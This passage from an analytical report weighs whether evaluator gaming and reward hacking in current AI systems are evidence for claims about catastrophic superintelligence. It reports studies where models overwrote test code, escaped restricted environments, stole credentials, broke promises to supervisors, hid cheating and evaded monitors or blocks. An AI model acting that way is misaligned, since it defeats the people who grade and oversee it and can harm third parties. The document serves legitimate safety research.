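Models rarely need to game problems they can solve, so gaming on a fixed benchmark can decline as models improve, even if they become more likely to game the problems they can't solve. Suppose a weak model can solve half the problems and games 10 per cent of the rest, while a strong one can solve 90 per cent and games 30 per cent of the rest. The weak model games 5 per cent of all the problems and the strong model games 3 per cent. On a harder benchmark, where the strong model can solve only 40 per cent of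 the problems, it would game 18 per cent. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that gaming may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

Researchers can remove this effect by using only tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, in an experiment that NIST, the US government's standards institute, described in late 2025. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. This is the best support for claim 2 when strength means a more able generator. But the experiment doesn't isolate ability, because more capable models have usually had more training on automatically graded tasks.

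Gaming also depends on opportunity. According to the same note, the company Scale AI found that models with internet access were looking up benchmark answers, and that blocking the site that hosted many of those answers lowered performance by about 15 per cent. Models without a search tool could not have cheated this way, however capable they were.

### The effect of training

Training can make a weak model game its evaluator often. *Steering RL Training* describes Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that was rewarded for solving programming problems but could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. After 80 to 100 training steps, it had learned to do so in every observed run, and it then gamed 79 per cent of the time in the evaluation. That rate is far above the 0.7 per cent recorded on HCAST for o3, a stronger model.

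Anthropic studied the same effect in a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one of the company's large Claude models in 80 environments they knew were exploitable. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that learned gaming is a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

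The model behaved this way mainly when it had a grader to satisfy. Without a clear grader or any way to earn reward by misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible.

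An earlier Anthropic experiment found wider effects. Models that learned to game coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, according to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. How far learned gaming spreads therefore seems to vary with the training, but two experiments are too few to show which details of the training matter.

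Anthropic's comparison holds model size fixed, so it can't test whether a stronger model would game more. But it shows that exploitable training tasks alone could cause a rise in gaming from one release to the next. Training can also reduce gaming. Anthropic writes that it puts significant effort into preventing and detecting gaming in its normal training, which could explain why its models gamed less over time in the *EVILGENIE* tests. One of the study's authors expects gaming to become harder to eliminate as models get smarter, but the experiment did not test this forecast.

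### Knowing and hiding

Claim 4 is that capable systems game their evaluators knowingly and hide it. The evidence for the first part is now fairly good. After o3 produced a plan to game a kernel task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted, so not all exploits are knowing.

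Clearer instructions did little to reduce gaming. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several additions to the prompt, including an instruction not to cheat, and o3 still planned to game in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR had also paid people to get the best score they could on its tasks, and knew of only one who had gamed in a similar way.

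For most of this period, models didn't hide their gaming. Both o3's chain of thought and its code comments described the exploits accurately. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, cites a finding that 72 per cent of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. The researcher behind that figure thinks it suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. An explicit rationale is therefore good evidence that the model planned the exploit, but weaker evidence that it knew it was cheating.

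GPT-5.6 Sol is the first model in this record whose tests provide evidence of both deliberate gaming and concealment. METR reports that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI's incident reports describe the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR gives no rate for such attempts, and it describes the misbehaviour as fairly overt. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

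Records like these can include concealment only when it failed. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, since OpenAI found that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in cleverer ways that a monitor is less likely to catch. METR suggested in 2025 that developers use a monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring function, instead of punishing the model when it gets caught.

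A falling rate of detected gaming could therefore mean that models have stopped gaming or that they hide it better. The chain of thought can help distinguish the two, provided the developer has not penalized the model for what it writes there. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such penalties. If gaming became rarer in a model trained without them, and plans to game also disappeared from its reasoning, that would be evidence against claim 4. The same decline would be much weaker evidence if the developer had penalized the model for writing such plans down.

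## Does gaming by a search loop tell us about an agent with goals?

Most of the exploits described so far come from search loops, but claims 4 and 5 are about systems that plan. A sceptic can therefore accept every case and still call it the wrong kind of evidence. For example, the spiky function that AlphaEvolve's overlap evaluator mis-scored survived because the loop keeps whatever scores well, and the function itself had no goal of getting a high ratio.

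The outer loop also has no model of the people who run it, so it can't plan to deceive them. It can only search the options they gave it. Every candidate in the overlap problem is a function, so even a longer search couldn't produce an action such as bribing a mathematician.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, makes this objection more precise by dividing optimization into two kinds. A selection process generates an option, evaluates it and tries another, and only the final choice matters. One example is simulated annealing, a standard method that repeatedly alters a solution at random and gradually accepts fewer changes that make it worse. A control process gets only one attempt, like a heat-seeking missile that flies a single path, where each turn changes what it can still hit.

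AlphaEvolve's outer loop is almost pure selection. A candidate that crashes only wastes some computing time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing control, because each step changed what they could do next and they couldn't undo a step that set off an alarm.

The distinction strengthens the objection, because gaming in search loops depends on being able to fail many times with little consequence. A loop with a million tries will almost certainly find the 1-in-100,000 exploit from the earlier calculation. An agent that chooses just as blindly, but is shut down by its overseers after one failed attempt, has only a 1-in-100,000 chance. To do better, it must predict which plan will work before trying any, and counts of exploits in search loops don't measure that ability.

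However, a system can do both. A chess program is a controller, because it can't take back a move, but it picks each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski writes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. An agent built like this can test actions in its model of the world and reject those that fail there before it acts, though the search is only as good as the model.

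Claim 1 then applies to the agent's planning. If an agent compares a thousand plans and picks the one its model rates highest, it will tend to pick a plan that the model overrates, just as a kernel search tends to pick a kernel that got a lucky timing. If the model overrates the plan's chance of fooling the overseers, the agent will try something that fails. This kind of gaming makes an agent less competent, so it doesn't support claim 5.

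Claims 4 and 5 require an optimizer whose model of the world includes its overseers and whose actions can affect them, so it doesn't help to ask whether a search loop is a "real" optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a trained model will itself be an optimizer. Its definition, which Demski quotes, requires an internal search for options that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer by this definition, because it keeps water in without searching for anything. AlphaEvolve's search-mode candidates meet the definition because each is itself a search program, but nobody would expect one to plot against its users.

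Demski doesn't think the line between selection and control is sharp, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing the same system. That fits AlphaEvolve fairly well. Internally, it is a scoring rule and a database. To a mathematician who spends a week repairing the evaluator and finds a new exploit after each repair, it can seem like an opponent, but that impression is poor evidence that it has a goal.

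### Trained by reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward. In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish. The robot may later work out what the button does, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because its training never strengthened any thoughts about it.

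Turner also rejects the argument that selection for reward must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as they can. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for earning reward.

The writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, as reported in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. The objection is most convincing for algorithms that choose actions by comparing expected rewards. Turner was writing about methods that strengthen past behaviour without such a comparison.

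Turner has since dropped one of his reasons, the assumption that a system knows nothing about reward early in training and so has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. That assumption fails for a language model, which has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that puts the reward signal above the task. He distinguishes such a system from one that finds unintended solutions, such as writing the test answers into a program. Nearly everything in the search-loop record is an unintended solution, so the record neither supports nor refutes his prediction.

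### Whatever does the selecting

Defenders of the prediction can reply that the argument for claims 1 to 3 does not depend on goals. It requires only a set of options, an imperfect score and a process that favours high scores. In OpenAI's reward-model experiments, picking the best of *n* answers and reinforcement learning both raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, although only reinforcement learning changed the model.

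*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of search more directly. It turns 72 sets of rules into simulations in which a language model proposes a strategy and a simulator scores the outcome. Thirty-two sets come from real regulations, without the later amendments that closed known loopholes. In one of these, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The search rediscovered hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to somewhere further on and getting off at a stopover in the real destination. Another twenty sets contain planted loopholes, and the last twenty have the same loopholes in invented worlds.

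The prompt included the rules and the scoring criteria but never asked for loopholes. Each method could try the same number of strategies. The table gives the average share of known amendments for which a method found a loophole that the amendment would close:

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples in one pass | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with a list of closed loopholes | 43% | 46% | 51% |
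| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Each of the four methods found around half the loopholes, and none was best on all three sets. This is good evidence that exploits don't depend on one selection method. It is weaker evidence that selection causes them, because all the methods used the same language model. Sampling in one pass, with no learning between attempts, did about as well as evolution on two of the sets. The model may just be good at suggesting loopholes, and its training data may have described the ones in the real regulations.

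The study also bears on claim 3. After each exploit, the system wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the prompt. In five simulations that ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Later strategies often used the same trick, reworded to comply with the new rule. Many of the automatic rules banned only the visible form of an exploit, which is the kind of patch Yudkowsky expected to fail. The result provides little evidence about repairs that limit what a candidate can do.

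This reply shows that claims 1 to 3 can apply to systems with or without goals, but it can't establish claim 4, because a process that needs no knowledge of its overseers is no evidence that any system has such knowledge.

### Training is also a search

A second reply is that developers make agents using reinforcement learning, which samples a model's outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on the same evaluator could therefore reinforce an exploit that a search loop finds.

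Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model first produces it during training. Suppose it does so once in a million attempts. A search with ten million candidates will almost certainly find the exploit and can keep it after a single appearance. A training run with 100,000 attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it, and one appearance would change the model only slightly. If the exploit appears once in a thousand attempts, the same run will encounter it about a hundred times.

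Training can also do more lasting harm than search. When AlphaEvolve finds a fake solution, the exploit is in a program that its users can delete. In training, the model retains what it learns, and developers then use that model for other tasks. CUDA-L1 combines training and search.

A model could learn a narrow habit from an exploit, such as editing test files, or a broader tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.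 A model that follows only users' preferences should build lists the way its documents say users prefer, while one that follows its grader should use the other method.

The team applied this test to two models that another group, Redwood Research, had rewarded for passing unit tests until they learned to edit the test files. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preference had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so selection on a faulty score seems to have made at least the first model more responsive to graders in general.

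The method isn't fully reliable. Højmark and colleagues checked it on three models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in two of them. The third, trained to please users, leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The team attributes this more to that model's training than to the method.

They also tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of one training run, before any safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. These were the rates at which it broke the promise:

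| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. That is worrying in a different way, because its honesty depended on what it thought would earn a good grade.

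But faulty evaluators may have had little to do with this change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same stretch of training and found that the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored, even though successful gaming remained very rare in the training tasks, as far as they could observe. A model can apparently learn to think about its grader because doing so also helps it earn legitimate reward. If so, fixing every exploit that search loops reveal might still leave developers with a model that tries to satisfy its grader.

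### What a written plan shows

The third reply is that a language model, unlike random mutation, can represent the evaluator and propose an attack on it. AlphaEvolve's generator did this in the logic puzzle when it wrote a plan to manipulate the simulated guards. Some newer loops use a coding agent as the generator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns that the risk of gaming is especially acute when such an agent can inspect and modify the evaluation code. The outer loop in these systems still works by selection, but each candidate comes from a controller that acts over many steps.

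The guards case shows that something in a search loop can model its evaluator, but it doesn't show that the generator wanted a high score. The generator's prompt contained earlier programs with their scores and a request for something better, and a plan to attack the guards is a competent continuation of that prompt. A novelist could write the same plan for a character without sharing the character's goal. Much of the persistence also came from the loop, which stored the bolder programs and put them into later prompts.

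Researchers also can't simply read a model's motive in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the reason for a model's misaligned actions is "not directly interpretable from reading the chain of thought". *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning with so many layers of "they would want me to think" that it permits almost any interpretation. The absence of a stated plan doesn't prove that the model had none. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of o3's transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

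A better test is whether the behaviour changes when what earns a high score changes. A spiky function fails this test because it stays the same when somebody repairs the integration. Its score collapses, and only the loop can find a replacement. The generator might pass, but the logic-puzzle run didn't test this. Researchers would have to give the generator the same puzzle while varying whether it believes manipulated answers count.

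The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026) draws a similar line between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". It attributes many everyday faults of AI models to the reflexes. Anthropic's Claude Opus, for instance, readily agrees that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, and then produces more of it. A model pursuing the user's approval would stop. One of the researchers behind the o3 experiments objected that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The post's author accepted this, but they still disagree about how much such behaviour occurs outside graded tasks.

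Even if a model pursued a grade flexibly, we wouldn't know its final goal. It might value the grade itself, or it might want the grade so that it can avoid retraining and keep some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish these two cases. The difference hardly matters for claim 4, because either model could knowingly game its evaluator. It matters more for claim 5, which depends on what a system does once no grader has power over it.

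"Competent continuation" shouldn't reassure anyone too much, though. A model that attacks its scorer whenever a prompt asks for a higher score will do so for anyone who writes such a prompt, whether or not it has goals of its own. The distinction still matters in practice because a developer can remove a dangerous prompt much more easily than a goal that the model brings to every task.

### Which claims carry over

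Claim 1 also applies to agents if some process in their training or planning chooses among options by an imperfect score, and some of those options exploit the imperfection. These conditions are mild, and training on automatically graded programming tasks often meets both.

Claim 2 carries over only in part to agents with goals. Search loops show what happens with more tries, but an agent in the world may get only one. The claim holds for such an agent only if being more capable lets it predict which exploit will work without repeated tries. The tests of agents described earlier give some support to this, but differences in training make the results harder to interpret.

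Claim 3 also applies to an agent with goals when people can't define what they want and respond to each exploit by adding another prohibition. An agent might also try to stop people from fixing the evaluator. We can't learn how likely that is from an ordinary search loop, because the loop has no way to stop a mathematician from rewriting the evaluator.

Claim 4 doesn't carry over. Ofria's digital organisms showed that even behaviour that looks like concealment needn't involve a plan. Evidence for it has to come from systems that can represent their overseers, such as those in METR's tests and the o3 experiments.

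A fake kernel doesn't confirm Claim 5 either, because it provides no evidence for the claim's further premises about an AI's aims and power.

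## Can present systems test a claim about superintelligence?

A long run of well-behaved systems might not refute claim 5, the claim about catastrophe, just as a fake kernel does not confirm it. Its supporters can reply that the claim is about an AI far stronger than any that exists, so the behavior of present systems is not evidence either way. Anyone who uses this reply, the *deferral argument*, to dismiss present successes cannot also cite present failures in support of the claim.

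### Before and After

The argument comes mainly from people in *agent foundations*, theoretical research on what ideal or very capable agents would do. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both worked on such research at MIRI, set it out at length in the online material for their 2025 book. A forum discussion, *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces the passage. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

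1. Researchers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this period Before.
2. The AI also has to be safe After, when an attempt to kill everyone would succeed.
3. After, the AI knows that it has a real chance to take over. Before, it has no such chance, so its behaviour may not show what it would do with one.
4. Researchers can stage a fake chance in the laboratory. What the AI's reaction means then depends on a theory of how it thinks, and that theory gets its first full test when the chance is real.

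They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse absolute power. Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

Others add that present AIs lack abilities the theory is about. *Sharp Left Turn discourse* points out that people can permanently correct what they know as they learn, while released AI models have no comparable ability. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that fast gains in ability may break many conditions for safety at once.

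An alignment researcher in the forum discussion objects that there will be many Bobs, each with more responsibility than the last, from an intern to a manager to the mayor of a real town. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, which the researcher finds very unlikely. The researcher expects visible failures that grow over time. Another participant replies that even if a monitor is improved after every such failure, its final test comes only when an AI really can take over.

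The strength of the deferral argument depends on the claim. An AI that understands its situation might behave well because misbehaviour wouldn't benefit it yet, which is the worry behind claims 4 and 5. A search loop never holds back an exploit for later use, so its record isn't misleading in this way.

### What the argument costs

Suppose a developer reports that a new model passed every test for gaming, and a supporter of the prediction answers that the model is too weak for the result to matter. The supporter may be right, but the AI CUDA Engineer was also far too weak, so the same person can't count its fake kernels as confirmation.

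Yudkowsky and Soares come close to counting present AIs as evidence for their theory while discounting them as evidence against it. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, they list six kinds of trouble with present AIs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, and write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts. Further down, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warn against assuming that lessons from them will transfer to superintelligence.

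Yudkowsky and Soares treat encouraging evidence more strictly. Researchers found that a model trained to write flawed code also behaved badly in unrelated ways, which suggests that good behaviours might occur together too. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as slightly encouraging evidence about weak AIs, but they don't think it matters much for superintelligence.

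In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize theories of superintelligence that make no testable predictions about earlier systems, calling them "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in the dispute because they work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They agree that demanding evidence from an existing superintelligence would be unreasonable. But they think the theory of AI doom most naturally predicts that AIs used in new situations will plot to kill everyone, and they say people use AIs this way every day and rarely, if ever, catch one doing so.

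S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. This is fair, but it means that the absence of such plots is not evidence for or against the theory. Supporters then need some other observation that could count against it.

The alignment researcher in the forum discussion points out a second problem with deferral. If superintelligence will require methods so different that present evidence doesn't apply to it, people should expect it later and worry less about present methods.

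### What narrow systems can test

Supporters of the prediction would do better to test claims 1 to 3 on present systems than to wait for superintelligence. These claims depend on optimization strength, not general intelligence, and some narrow systems already search harder within one task than any person could.

MIRI already uses narrow systems as evidence about superintelligence. *The Problem*, its summary of the danger, cites board games and protein structure prediction, where AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing it. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, does something similar with *Vingean uncertainty*, the idea that an observer can predict that a stronger player will win but not which moves it will make. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in this position. AlphaEvolve's users could likewise expect the score to rise,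 but not that a program would redefine the length of a list.

Even the forum discussion about Before and After draws on evidence from present systems. One participant supports claim 2 by citing over-optimized models as a sign that a method can look good under light optimization pressure and fail under more.

Anyone who argues this way has to accept evidence against the claims as well as evidence for them. If a much stronger successor to AlphaEvolve searched against a patched but inexact evaluator and found no new exploit, supporters couldn't dismiss the result on the grounds that the system wasn't a superintelligence, since it would have the one property that claims 1 to 3 require. The test would provide little evidence about claims 4 and 5.

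### The case for ordinary bugs

The main alternative to the strong prediction is that these exploits are ordinary bugs, which people will find and fix as they do in other software.

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who also worked on the resampling study described earlier, put this view in a broader context in *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject the tendency to treat AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed society enormously. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict what it will be like in the foreseeable future and to advise how to treat it.

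Their view suggests that a faulty evaluator in program search calls for better engineering and is little evidence about the fate of humanity. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. If he is right, closing loopholes will be part of many people's jobs. NIST also treats gaming as a matter of test design and says that a scoring function has to capture what the evaluators intend and be hard to game.

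Barnett and colleagues count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because present systems already do it, but they see a huge difference between reward hacking and human extinction. They say developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing the problems they found. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise argues that safeguards can evolve along with the models.

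The ordinary-bug reading fits much of the search-loop record, including the faulty KernelBench tasks and the incomplete transaction schedules. But this reading can become unfalsifiable too. Once an exploit is found, anyone can name the missing check and call it a bug, so even an endless series of exploits would not count against the reading. Its supporters need to say in advance how soon they expect repairs to stop failing.

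### How much an observation is worth

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far an observation should change the odds between two views. It is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | strong prediction) / P(observation | ordinary bugs).

Here the strong prediction is that claims 1 to 3 hold for hard searches against inexact evaluators. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the last column starts from a 50 per cent belief in the strong prediction:

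| Observation | If the strong prediction is right | If these are ordinary bugs | Likelihood ratio | New belief in the strong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search games its evaluator | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The search doesn't game it | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Repairs fail repeatedly | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Repairs soon hold | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 27% |

Gaming by itself barely changes the odds, because both sides expected it. It would take 24 independent cases of gaming to shift them as much as one case in which repairs keep failing. The known cases aren't independent, since several come from the same benchmark.

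Gaming can reasonably count for more than a clean record. Suppose serious gaming by today's models has a probability of 30 per cent if the theory is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. Gaming then triples the odds in the theory's favour, while a clean record lowers them by only 22 per cent. But on these figures gaming was unlikely even if the theory is right, so its supporters can't claim to have predicted it. If they claim to have been 95 per cent sure of it, as in the table, they have to accept that a clean record would halve the theory's odds.

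The deferral argument amounts to giving every observation of a present system a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about friendly chatbots. They argue that an AI that wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in typical cases, so they look at unusual cases instead.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies and might be planning to poison everyone. The cookies indeed don't distinguish a generous colleague from a poisoner, but people eat them because they already believe poisoners are rare. The two sides disagree about the equivalent starting belief for AI, and further friendly conversations can't resolve this because they are equally likely on either view.

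The ratio of 3.5 for failed repairs applies only if somebody picked the evaluator before knowing how its repairs would turn out. Suppose ten teams repair their evaluators, and the public hears only about the worst case. On the ordinary-bug view, the chance that at least one team's repairs fail repeatedly is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. On the strong prediction, it is nearly 100 per cent, so the ratio for that report is only about 1.1.

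A full count across all ten cases would be far more informative. If the cases are independent, the odds would rise about 340-fold if repairs failed repeatedly in seven of them, but fall by more than half if they did so in only four. The mathematicians who kept restarting AlphaEvolve describe failed repairs but give no such count.

Strong evidence for claim 3 would only slightly raise the probability of claim 5. Suppose catastrophe requires the strong prediction and the further premises about an AI's aims and power, and those premises have a 10 per cent chance of all being true. Raising belief in the strong prediction from 50 to 78 per cent then raises the probability of catastrophe from 5 to 7.8 per cent.

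### Prediction and accommodation

These probabilities are easier to trust if people state them before they see the result. Philosophers of science distinguish *prediction* from *accommodation*, which means fitting a theory to facts already known.

Imre Lakatos held that a research programme makes progress when it predicts *novel facts*, which its rivals gave no reason to expect, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. It degenerates if its supporters only adjust it after each surprise. John Worrall argued that *use-novelty* matters more than when a fact was discovered, so an old fact can support a theory if nobody used the fact to build it. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when Einstein explained it with general relativity. The oddity still supported the theory, because general relativity had no adjustable number that Einstein could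 have set to match the orbit.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) explained why successful prediction is often better evidence for a theory than fitting known data. Someone who already has all the data can overfit, since a sufficiently wiggly curve will pass through any ten points but may miss the eleventh badly. If they predict the eleventh point without seeing it, they can't have adjusted the curve to fit it. Programmers hold back test data for the same reason. Hitchcock and Sober see no special merit in prediction when there is no danger of overfitting.

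By these standards, the five claims deserve very different amounts of credit.

Nobody used the AI CUDA Engineer or AlphaEvolve to formulate claim 1, so their exploits are use-novel. They are hardly novel in Lakatos's sense, because sceptics also expect evaluators to have faults. Few writers seem to have argued in print over whether these cases confirm the prediction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the Sakana "blooper" in Import AI as another example of AI that sometimes breaks the rules if it can win that way. He compared such behaviour to accountants interpreting the tax code creatively. His reading supports claim 1, but he doesn't present the Sakana case as evidence of catastrophe.

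The reward-model experiments came after claim 2, so they are also use-novel. A sceptic could have predicted the widening gap from ordinary noise alone, but the fall in the gold score was a riskier prediction.

The prediction that more capable models would game more was also risky, and the results are mixed. MIRI cites one study that found this pattern except in OpenAI's GPT models, another that found it except in Claude models, and a third that found the opposite trend. Anyone who attributes the exceptions to differences in training only after seeing them is fitting an explanation to the data.

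The new part of claim 3 is that patches that hold against a weak system fail against a stronger one. MIRI reports that agents often escalate when developers block one approach. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Other agents moved from published papers to a test's source code, and then to copies on third-party sites. These cases fit claim 3, but a collection of them can't show how often a block worked.

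Claim 4 is the most novel prediction. Ordinary bugs don't plan, so the ordinary-bug view gives no reason to expect a system to cheat knowingly and cover it up. What METR found about GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore stronger evidence than fake kernels.

The misbehaviour has competing explanations, though. Barnett and colleagues regard the examples on Yudkowsky and Soares's list as human rather than alien, and people do cheat and hide it. Language models also learn from text that includes many stories about deceptive machines, and perhaps these predictions too. A model that imitated such stories would fulfil the prediction for a different reason than the theory gives.

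No novel fact supports Claim 5. Deferral was already in the Arbital articles before language models turned out to be friendly, so the claim's supporters didn't invent it afterwards to rescue the theory. But deferral only gives a reason to expect no evidence from present systems, which doesn't support the claim.

Barnett and colleagues also write that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. If so, the theory can at best explain that behaviour after the fact. A sceptical review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of their book unproven and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. A system that exploits its evaluator provides slight evidence on the first question and almost none on the others.

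### Where the views differ

The first exploit in a new evaluator can't decide between the strong prediction and ordinary bugs, and neither can a sound result from an exact evaluator or a polite conversation with a chatbot. These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | Strong prediction | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A team keeps repairing an inexact evaluator while the search gets stronger | new exploits keep appearing | exploits run out after a few repairs |
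| A much more capable generator searches against an evaluator that earlier repairs had made safe | many of the old patches fail | most of the old patches hold |
| Teams gain years of experience in writing evaluators | stronger searches keep gaming common on new problems | gaming becomes rarer, like other familiar bugs |
| Models of different ability get the same training and tasks they can't solve honestly | more capable models game more | ability makes no consistent difference |
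| Developers fix known exploits and never penalize models for their written reasoning | plans to cheat and hide it persist | such plans become rare |

The last row bears on claim 4, and the others on claims 2 and 3. The useful disagreement about claim 5 is over warning signs. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position. It argues that the worry about alien drives has real force, but less for AIs of intermediate ability, which don't need long-term goals to be useful. It also argues that these are the AIs human researchers are most directly responsible for making safe.

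The alignment researcher in the forum discussion expects bad tendencies to appear in such systems long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was far more serious than a fake kernel, fits that expectation. But it doesn't refute the deferral argument, because one of that argument's defenders had allowed for early attempts that were unlikely to succeed.

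The researcher also asked what evidence from current AIs would change the pessimists' expectations. One participant named near-zero failure rates on safety tests within a model's abilities, or a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, works internally. Either would substantially change that participant's expectations, though probably not their overall view. Another warned against treating a falling failure rate as the goal, because researchers who push the rate down will feel they are making progress whether or not they have removed the cause of the failures.
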